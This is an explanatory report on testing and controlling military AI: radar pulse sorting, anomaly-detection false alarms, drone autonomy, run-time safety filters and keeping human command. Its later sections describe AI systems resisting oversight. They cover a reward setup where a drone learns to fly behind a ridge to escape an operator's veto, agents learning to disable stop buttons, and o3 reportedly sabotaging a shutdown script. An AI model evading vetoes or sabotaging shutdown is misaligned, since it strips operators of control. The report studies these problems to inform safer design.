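An unsupervised system is harder to test than a flight policy because testers often have no right answers to compare its output with, whereas they can at least agree on what counts as a crash. Armed forces use unsupervised learning mostly to sort and flag information for people, and it seldom picks a target. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* similarly describes American military AI in general as mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It also reports that these tools greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran. A sorting mistake can therefore still affect many later decisions before anyone notices it.

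### Sorting radar pulses

A military receiver may pick up pulses from dozens of radars at once in one mixed stream. Software has to separate them by radar, a process called deinterleaving, before an analyst can work out which radar belongs to an air-defence battery. The receiver records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, direction and strength.

Older software tells radars apart by looking for regular gaps between pulses. If one radar sends a pulse every 700 microseconds and another every 1,000, both gaps recur in the recording, and the software can separate the two radars. But *BladeSEI* (2026), which presents a radar dataset, notes that software-defined radars can change their settings from one pulse to the next. The software may then count one radar as several.

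Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Pulse Deinterleaving with Transformer Based Deep Metric Learning*, used a neural network instead. The team came from the Alan Turing Institute and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their network turns each pulse into a point described by eight numbers, taking the surrounding pulses into account. Training compares three pulses at a time, two from the same radar and one from a different radar:

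loss = max(distance to same radar − distance to different radar + 1.9, 0)

If the two matching pulses are 0.5 apart and the non-matching pulse is 2 away, the loss is 0.4, and training moves the matching pulses closer together and the non-matching one farther away. When the system is in use, a clustering program, HDBSCAN, groups the points that lie densely together. Users don't have to specify the number of radars in advance, and the program can leave stray pulses ungrouped.

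Only the final grouping step is unsupervised. The network trained on labelled pulses, which were easy to produce because the source of each simulated pulse is known. On 10,000 simulated recordings, each with 1,000 pulses from 2 to 20 radars, the method scored 0.882 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is no better than chance.

A harder test gave worse results. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) presents almost three billion simulated pulses, with up to 110 radars in a recording, though its own statistics list no more than 90. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.58 for a similar method on this dataset. F1 combines how pure each group is with how many of a radar's pulses it contains, and 1 is perfect. Clustering without the trained network scored only 0.24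 to 0.26 on the V-measure, which also runs from 0 to 1. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but most of the performance seems to come from the labelled training.

Even 0.58 may slightly overstate the network's performance. Agnihotri and Kaur took their test pulses from later in the same ten files they used for training, so many of the radars had probably already appeared in training. Their program also handled about 15,000 pulses a second, too few to keep up with the dataset's busier recordings, which average nearly a million pulses in about ten seconds.

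Researchers in China are working on the same problem. *A Temporal-Pulse Amplitude Clustering-Based Unknown Radar Emitter Signal Sorting Method* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence-funded method for clustering pulses from unknown radars.

The sorted pulses usually go to an analyst or a warning display. But some jammers respond to a radar automatically, and Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto radars by itself. If a weapon like that relied on a learned grouping, a sorting error could lead directly to an attack.

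### Unusual movement, new terrain and unlabelled archives

Anomaly detection looks for data that doesn't fit the usual pattern. Lee, Valisetty and colleagues (2018), in *Current and Future Applications of Machine Learning for the US Army*, suggested using it on thousands of security cameras, so that guards would see only the odd clips. It could also search vehicle movements recorded from the air. The software describes each journey with a few numbers, such as speed, time of day and distance from the road, and learns the average and usual spread of each. A simple score then adds up how far a journey is from normal:

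score = Σ ((value − average) / standard deviation)²

On a road where vehicles average 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h is three standard deviations above average and gets 9 points for speed. The software flags every journey whose score exceeds a threshold. Developers often set the threshold to flag a fixed share of journeys, such as the top 1%. That detector will flag 1,000 journeys out of 100,000 even on a day when none of them involve the enemy.

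Unlabelled data can also help a target recogniser adapt to a new sensor or new terrain. Many image networks rescale their internal values as they go:

rescaled value = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x in the training photographs. Suppose those photographs were taken in summer, when x averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. An army truck that produces 14 is rescaled to (14 − 10)/2 = 2. Snow makes everything brighter, so the average rises to 16 and the same truck produces 20. The network rescales this to (20 − 10)/2 = 5, a value that may never have occurred in training. Developers can fix this by recalculating μ from unlabelled snow photographs, which brings the truck back to 2.

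In 2020, Steffen Schneider and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs with added noise, blur, snow and fog. Without any labelling, recalculating the averages cut a standard network's error score from 76.7 to 62.2, where 100 is the score of an older network. But the method assumes that only the conditions have changed. If the new pictures come from a depot full of army trucks, the average rises because of the trucks, and the correction can remove the signal the recogniser needs.

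The most ambitious use is to pretrain a model on military archives through self-supervised learning, as Kaiming He's team did with everyday photographs. Gunn and colleagues propose a similar approach for radar, in which a model trains first on unlabelled pulses and then on a few labelled examples for each task. They suggest this as future research and give no results.

In the dissertation *War Machine Learning* (2026), former Finnish naval officer Vasankari argues that data is the main constraint on military AI. In one of its studies, models failed on sonar images because the sensor data was poor, and a large archive of such images would probably not help much. Vasankari also finds that armed forces depend on commercial models that don't suit their needs, and suggests that they jointly train their own models through federated learning.

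### No answer key

To check the radar software on real recordings, a tester needs to know which radar sent each pulse, and the enemy won't provide that information. Gunn and colleagues explain that the labels on real pulses usually come from existing sorting software, so a network trained on them would learn to copy that software. They knew of only one paper in their field that used real data.

Testing on those labels has the same problem. If the old software splits one changeable radar into three and the new software correctly reports one, the test will count the correct answer as an error.

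Simulated pulses have true labels, but they test the software only in a simplified world. For example, the Turing dataset leaves out echoes from hills and buildings.

A good score can also hide a mistake that matters to a commander. The V-measure combines homogeneity, h, which is high when each group contains pulses from only one radar, with completeness, c, which is high when each radar's pulses are all in one group:

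V = 2hc / (h + c)

Suppose two radars send four pulses each, and the software splits one radar's pulses into two groups of two. Each group contains pulses from only one radar, so homogeneity (h) is 1. Completeness is about 0.67, and the V-measure (V) is 0.8. That score looks respectable even though the commander now thinks there are three radars instead of two.

It is harder to check whether the groups mean anything to an army. Suppose k-means sorts four vehicles into two groups by length and speed. Each vehicle is either 5 or 12 metres long and travels at either 40 or 80 km/h, with one vehicle for each combination. If the lengths are in metres, the best two groups are slow and fast, because the speeds differ by 40 and the lengths by only 7. If the lengths are in centimetres, they differ by 700, and the best two groups are short and long. Both groupings are valid, but neither separates army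 trucks from coaches.

Developers normally put the numbers on a common scale first, but someone still has to choose which numbers to include. That choice is harder to see when a network works on images, and the network may group vehicles by shadow length or by which camera filmed them. Testers can repeat the clustering on different halves of the data to see if the same groups reappear. This exposes groups that arose by chance, but a division between morning and evening footage would easily pass the test.

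Some military categories aren't in the data. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. Software might sort the pulses from its radars perfectly and still fail to identify which army owns each radar.

### When one vehicle in a thousand is hostile

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 vehicle tracks, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the rest.

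| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged tracks are hostile:

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

The same effect made five in six of the truck recogniser's alarms false in the valley, but here hostile vehicles are ten times rarer. Even if the detector flagged all 100, the hostile share of flagged tracks would rise only to 9%. Cutting false alarms helps far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the flagged tracks would be hostile.

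The detector is still useful. Hostile tracks make up 8% of the tracks it flags, compared with 0.1% of all tracks. An analyst who needs two minutes per track can review the 1,089 flagged tracks in about 36 hours, while reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours. The list becomes a problem when the person who receives it doesn't know that only 8% of the tracks on it are hostile.

With real unlabelled data, the developers don't know it either. They can count the 1,089 flags, but they wouldn't know the 90% or the 1%, which are given in the example.

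### Why unusual doesn't mean hostile

If a drone attacked every flagged vehicle in the example, it would hit eleven non-hostile vehicles for each hostile one. War makes civilians behave unusually. An ambulance drives unusually fast, a family fleeing a bombardment may leave the road, and a farmer may work at night because it is safer. The detector would flag vehicles like these more often than ordinary traffic, so it is likely to do worst in the places where an army most wants to use it.

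The enemy, meanwhile, has every reason to look ordinary. A driver carrying shells can keep to the speed limit and travel at rush hour. (An enemy could also feed misleading data into the archive beforehand, so that its own behaviour looks normal.)

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. An 8% chance that someone is hostile leaves a great deal of doubt, so the rule fairly clearly applies.

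Armies can make this mistake without machine learning. During the 2000s and 2010s, the United States carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, attacking unidentified people because their behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. Critics objected that ordinary men in those areas often behaved the same way. Software could apply such a pattern to far more people, and its scores may seem more scientific than an officer's hunch.

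### Checks that need only a few labels

Developers can learn a lot by labelling a small test set. In the vehicle example, analysts could pick 200 of the 1,089 flagged tracks at random and investigate each one. They would find about 16 hostile vehicles, which would put the hostile share of all flagged tracks at roughly 4% to 12%. That estimate is precise enough to show that nobody should attack on a flag alone.

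Finding out what the detector missed is much harder. The 98,911 unflagged tracks include only ten hostile ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. An army could instead have some of its own vehicles drive the way it expects the enemy to drive, and count how many the detector flags. This tests only behaviour the testers thought of, so it will probably overestimate the share of enemy vehicles the detector would flag.

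People should also name the groups. An analyst looks at samples from each group and labels it "delivery vans", "army trucks" or "unknown", for example. A second analyst should do the same independently. If their names differ, the samples don't clearly support them. "Unknown" has to remain an acceptable answer, and the software shouldn't be able to change it to "hostile" later. The names also need checking after every retraining, because the method numbers its groups arbitrarily and group 3 may become group 5.

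The most important safeguard is to use the output only as a cue for further checks. Whitty notes that the same data can serve both surveillance and an attack, but a mistake is far more serious in an attack, so he wants a person in the loop when an army develops and prioritises targets. Suppose a second camera checks the 1,089 flagged vehicles, and also catches 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 81 hostile vehicles and 10 others would remain, raising the hostile share from 8% to 89%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag vehicles for being far from a road, both will wrongly flag the farmer.

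### General-purpose models on drones

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, also begin without labels. During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text, and the loss depends on the probability p that it gave to the piece that really came next:

loss = −log p

A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Many models also train on pictures. Developers then tune the model on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. Because all three kinds of learning shape the finished model, a tester has to deal with the problems of each, including the reward gaming that large models still show.

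Such a model could let a drone follow an order like "find the trucks that left the depot and ignore the aid convoy". GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* examines how soon this could work where an enemy jams the link to outside computers. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations.

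GovAI concludes that general-purpose systems can't yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast but can't handle many of the complicated decisions on a battlefield. Large models can, but they haven't proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time.

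Memory is another obstacle. A model needs roughly this much:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion takes up 500. The Russian V2U uses a computer from Nvidia's Jetson Orin series, the largest of which have 64 gigabytes. Bigger chips also weigh more, cost more and use more power.

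A drone can use a remote computer over a radio link, but the enemy can jam or exploit the link. Some designs split the work between the drone and the remote computer. *AVERY* (2025), a system for disaster-response drones, runs the first part of a vision-language model on board, then compresses the result and sends it to a remote computer, which runs the rest. A second, low-resolution stream keeps the operator informed. Splitting the model saves power on the drone, but the detailed analysis still depends on the link.

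GovAI therefore expects armies to mix approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would first run on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive drones, while mass-produced drones would have simpler autonomy. If hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, models as capable as today's best won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years.

That forecast covers only whether the model fits. GovAI adds that performance and speed also have to improve, and advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots. But it thinks armies will field less reliable systems anyway, especially for non-lethal work or where there are no civilians or friendly troops.

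There is also a way around the memory limit, which is to leave the large model on the ground and have it write the drone's software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested this in simulation. Each model wrote code to steer a small drone into a vehicle that an operator had already marked, and could revise the code after each of its launches. Three of the Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did as follows:

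| Share of launches that hit | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| The same vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

When the vehicle was drab, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or an evading driver. These conditions are common in war, so the results are some way from a usable weapon. The models also never had to choose a target. Anthropic has added filters to block this use of its models after finding people misusing them for weapons work.

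This arrangement helps testers because the product is ordinary code. Engineers can read it and test it in parts, and it stays the same until someone changes it.

### What is harder to verify in a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model on board a drone would be much harder to check than a truck recogniser. Testers can write down what counts as a mistake for the recogniser because it has only one task. A model that takes orders in plain language has no fixed list of tasks, and its output can depend on how the operator phrases the order. These properties also rule out the proof methods that work on a small flight policy.

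Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, argues that the United States needs AI in defence to stay competitive. But TechSpot reports that he also finds it hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure, given that similar civilian models sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping.

A pretrained model may already have seen the test data. Anthropic had to check for this when it asked models to work out where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The posts had been public since 2010, so the models might have memorised them. Anthropic also gave each model only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than always guessing New York. Their results with the posts therefore probably came from reading them. Military testers would need a similar check, which is harder if the developer won't say what the model trained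 on.

Models that have learned from captions can also give too much weight to writing. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper note with the word "iPod" on it to an apple, and their model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Newer models are better, but an army would have to test whether a word painted on a lorry can change how its drone classifies the lorry.

Average-case results can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, the best model located outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, much lower than expert players achieve in a similar guessing game. That is impressive for an analyst deciding where to look next but useless for aiming a weapon, because more than three quarters of the guesses were off by over a kilometre.

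GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop tests to check whether autonomous systems meet the standard of human decisions in harsh, realistic conditions. Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie study, also calls for more spending on test environments and on teams that try to break the systems, and warns against deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity.

### What the developers would allow

In 2026 the leading American AI companies had to say publicly whether their models could go into autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive answered on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supports partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and says fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical for defence. His statement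 gives a judgement about present reliability, without test results.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and in March it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient reason to see continued use of Claude as a national-security risk.

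OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) also rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract's ban is narrower and covers the model independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this clause alone may exclude little. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later loosens them.

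OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, with its own filters and staff involved, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true when the enemy is jamming communications. But GovAI expects the most capable drone autonomy to depend on remote computers at first, so when a drone can stay connected, the filters and staff would have to prevent the model from being used in a fully autonomous weapon.

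Google signed its own agreement in late April. Under the contract, as quoted by The Next Web, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. The Pentagon's directive also uses the word "appropriate", which leaves much room for interpretation. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

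GovAI warns that if American companies refuse to support models that run on drones, the US military may have to choose between Chinese open-weight models and weaker American ones. It suggests that the companies give vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions. Open-weight models have an advantage for testers, who can freeze a copy and examine it for as long as they like. But once an army has downloaded the weights, the developer has no practical way to stop it from putting them in a weapon.

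## Whether people can keep command while a learned system acts

Nobody can test a learned policy in every situation it will meet, so militaries also want a way to stop it while it is acting. They can put a simpler program on board that overrides it, or give a person a stop button. Fighter aircraft have carried such programs for years, and these programs work well against dangers that sensors can measure. A person can judge much more, but needs a working link to the machine, enough time, and some reason to doubt it.

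### A monitor, a backup and a switching rule

Engineers call the first option run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts. A monitor tracks the aircraft and its main controller's commands. A backup controller can perform one or a few simple manoeuvres that engineers trust. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

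The main controller can be a pilot, ordinary software or a learned policy. The monitor doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time developers retrain the policy. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to people's confidence in the main controller and can't replace that confidence.

The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

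Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if it began its recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the jet is clear. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 rescues and 13 pilots saved. Neither page has a date, so the difference may just be one later rescue. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground.

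The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out when a rescue would count as interference, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act only in the last second and a half before it would be too late. One pilot warned that after a single false alarm, pilots would probably switch the system off.

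Pilots are allowed to switch off the monitor, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. A learned policy shouldn't be able to switch it off, because if any of its commands could disable the monitor, the policy might learn to use that command through trial and error.

### Slowing down before the limit

A monitor that waits until a drone reaches its minimum height will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling toward a wall at 100 miles per hour and only two feet away, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. A barrier function therefore restricts how fast the system may approach a limit.

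Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the state x that is at least 0 in every safe state and falls to 0 at the limit. At each step, a filter then picks:

the action closest to the policy's own, such that the rate of change of h ≥ −a × h(x)

Here a is a positive number that engineers choose. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this form to train robots.

If h is a drone's height above a floor and a is 0.1 per second, the drone may descend at no more than 0.1 × 300 = 30 metres per second at 300 metres, 10 metres per second at 100 metres, and not at all at the floor. If the policy commands a descent of 25 metres per second at 100 metres, the filter cuts it to 10 and doesn't change the sideways motion. If the policy commands 5, the filter changes nothing. A drone that starts at 300 metres and always descends as fast as the filter allows will be at 100 metres after 11 seconds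 and at 10 metres after 34 seconds from the start, and in theory will never reach the floor.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can decelerate as fast as the rule requires, which is a² × h. With a at 0.1, the drone must slow at 3 metres per second squared at 300 metres, about a third of gravity. With a at 1, the filter would allow a descent of 100 metres per second at 100 metres, and the drone would then need a pull-up of about ten times gravity, too much even for an F-16.

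Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a relative of this method on the X-62A, the F-16 that AI software had flown in dogfights a year earlier. Their filter doesn't look for the nearest safe action. It blends the pilot's command with a backup turn, and the backup's share grows as the jet approaches a limit:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

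The backup has full control at the limit, where h is 0 and λ is 1, and almost none far from the limit, where λ is close to 0. The number β sets how sharply the backup's share of control changes in between.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to fly the jet below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet and outside a permitted area. The filter kept the jet within these limits on all 14 test points. But the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. It also briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's simple model represents.

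This is good evidence that a filter can keep a fast jet within measured limits even when someone is trying to break them. But the pilot had only a few flights to look for a weakness, such as the fact that the filter's model left out wind. A policy that trains against a filter in simulation may get millions of flights.

### Policies that lean on the filter

Developers can train a policy with its filter switched on, so that it practises without crashing. The policy may then come to depend on the filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, some with the filter (run-time assurance) and some without, to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They then tested each with the filter on and off. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simulated robot that had to reach a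 goal without hitting obstacles.

| Task and training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, filter plus a penalty each time it steps in | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, filter plus the same penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Obstacle course, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Obstacle course, filter plus a safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

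The robot that trained with the filter alone did worse without it than a robot with no safety training, which succeeded 51.4% of the time. It had never experienced a collision, so its training hadn't taught it to avoid one. A penalty or a safety reward usually helps because the policy earns less when the filter has to step in, though the second row shows that it doesn't always help enough. Chance also played a part. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten copies of each design from different random starting points, and only some came to depend on the filter. The pendulum policies trained with PPO did so only when the developers replaced the policy's actions with the filter's corrections in the training data.

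More recent work mostly accepts the dependence and keeps the filter on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce a policy's long-run performance if the same filter is used in both training and deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against each other, the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that don't trigger it.

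Experiments support this. In *FAITH* (2026), when researchers left the filter out of training and added it afterwards, the policy earned less reward because it hadn't adapted to being corrected. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simulated quadcopter without any filter was less steady and needed new commands more often. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy for drifting a car learned faster with a filter and needed fewer corrections as it improved.

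A permanent filter is probably right for a factory robot. But an enemy may jam or blind the sensor that a weapon's filter uses, and a policy that depends on the filter will then fail with it. Testing the policy with the filter off takes almost no effort in a simulator, and a commander should see the result.

### Nobody can measure who is a civilian

A barrier function needs a quantity that sensors can measure, a model of how it changes, and controls that can change it. Height and distance from a line on a map meet all three requirements. A person's civilian status meets none of them, because sensors can't measure it, it doesn't fall gradually toward zero as the drone flies closer, and the drone's motors can't change it.

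Developers could write a shield as a barrier function that blocks strikes when the recogniser's confidence is below 99%, but the constraint would still apply only to the recogniser's estimate, not to the harm a strike causes.

Weapons have one advantage here because their backup, holding fire, is simple. It needs no flying skill, and a drone can do it at any time before it hits its target or releases a weapon. Adding a cautious monitor to an attack drone therefore has little downside, but on a system that defends a ship, holding fire may let a missile through. Someone still has to decide when to hold fire, and deciding this to protect civilians takes judgement, which is the main reason to keep a person involved.

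### When a reward favours avoiding the stop button

A policy can learn to avoid an operator's veto without having any concept of an operator. Suppose a simulated drone receives a reward of 10 for each strike, but nothing if an operator vetoes the strike by radio, which happens three times in ten. Flying straight to the target earns 7 on average. If the simulator also models hills that block radio, the drone can detour behind a ridge where no veto can reach it. The detour reduces the reward by 1, so the drone earns 9 and training will favour that route.

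Developers could also give the drone a reward of 10 for obeying a veto. The direct route would then earn 10 and the ridge 9, so the drone would no longer gain by taking the ridge. But the size of the reward has to be right. If it were 12, the drone would do best by picking targets that the operator is likely to veto.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that the learning method matters too. Their example was a robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Whether it does depends on how the method estimates the value of each move:

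Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a drone earns a reward of 10 for a strike and 0 when the operator forces it to turn back, which happens on half its approaches. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa values the approach at 5 and will switch to a target worth 6 where nobody interferes. Q-learning still values the approach at 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still to strike, so the interruptions don't lead it to switch targets. Orseau and Armstrong called methods like Q-learning safely interruptible, provided that the interruptions still allow enough exploration. Developers also have to record a veto as the drone's own action, "hold fire". If they record it as a strike that earned nothing, Q-learning will also learn to avoid the target.

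PPO, the method behind most of the policies in the drone experiments, learns from the actions it takes, so it is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested both types in a small grid world in 2017. The program was stopped partway to its goal on half its trips, but it could detour to a button that disabled the stopping. A method related to PPO learned to press the button, while one descended from Q-learning did not.

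### Doubt as a reason to wait

In a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would do best by leaving its off switch alone. They concluded that the machine should be unsure what people want and treat their decision to stop it as information about that.

Say a drone estimates a 60% chance that a strike is worth +10 to its commander and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Striking at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and holding fire is worth 0. If the drone waits for an operator who always judges correctly, the good strikes go ahead and the bad ones don't, so waiting is worth 6. In general, if U is the value of the action to the commander:

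average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for a perfect operator, and the right side is the value of acting now or switching off, whichever is better. The two sides are equal when the machine is already certain, so it then gains nothing by waiting.

Real operators make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the drone estimates a 95% chance that the strike is good, striking at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the operator is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, which is better only when e is below about 9.5%. So if the operator is tired and makes mistakes more often than that, the drone would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the operator. Its confidence may also be badly wrong, as the truck recogniser's was over the valley.

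The theory also describes a machine that few developers build. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a complete description of what people want, so the system has no uncertainty about their wishes for the operator to resolve.

Large language models provide some evidence that training for results can make a system resist being stopped. In 2025, Palisade, which ran the chess experiment, also gave o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. A small flight policy may well be able to find the ridge, even though it can't rewrite a script.

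The safest design has a stop control that the policy cannot affect. The VENOM jets have a switch that lets the pilot retake control, and a drone can have a separate receiver that cuts power to the trigger whatever the policy commands. Developers should also check whether the policy's routes pass through places where that receiver gets no signal.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the society's account of his talk, quoted by Willison (2023), a simulated drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had "reinforced" destroying the sites. The drone treated the operator's refusals as interference with that mission and attacked the operator. Later in the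 story, the developers penalised the drone for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The widely reported incident never happened, even in simulation. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) reports that Hamilton told the society he had misspoken. The society's correction, reprinted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

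So the story is a reasonable thought experiment with the same structure as the ridge example, but it isn't evidence of what any military system has done. It also depends on some odd design choices. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things a drone can bomb, the policy would have to be free to target them, and strikes without approval would have to score points. A developer who required approval before giving any reward would remove most of the incentive, because killing the operator would also end the approvals. The ridge example needs fewer odd choices, because a good simulator should include hills and radio.

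### Jammed links

Armies are more likely to lose command for ordinary reasons, such as jamming. Kirichenko (2024) reports in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* that jamming cut off every video feed of a Ukrainian brigade in May 2024, as Russia opened an offensive in the Kharkiv region. Some soldiers lose the signal to their drones within a mile of take-off.

A drone with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can stop a strike but doesn't have to approve it, will still strike if the link fails, unless engineers program it to turn back when it stops receiving a fresh signal every few seconds. But then anyone with a jammer can turn it back. Armies want autonomy mainly because of jamming, so they have a strong reason to leave that rule out when jamming would prevent the operator from intervening.

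### Decisions in seconds, and trust that comes too easily

A ship that detects a missile six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, has 20 seconds before it arrives. Navies have let automatic guns fire in such cases for decades. An attack drone is slower and can often circle, so the shortage of time is partly the choice of whoever sets the countdown.

In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the border between Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had misclassified as an enemy missile, killing both people aboard. A human crew made the decision to fire, but the British inquiry found that they had only about a minute to decide and that the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked information that might have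 helped them catch the mistake.

Experiments have found similar trust in machines that had just performed badly. In 2016, researchers at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and for some of them it took a wrong turn. The researchers then filled the corridor with smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although they had come in past a marked exit.

Knowing a little about AI may make this worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a bit more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. An army can apply this by training operators past the stage where they rely on AI too much.

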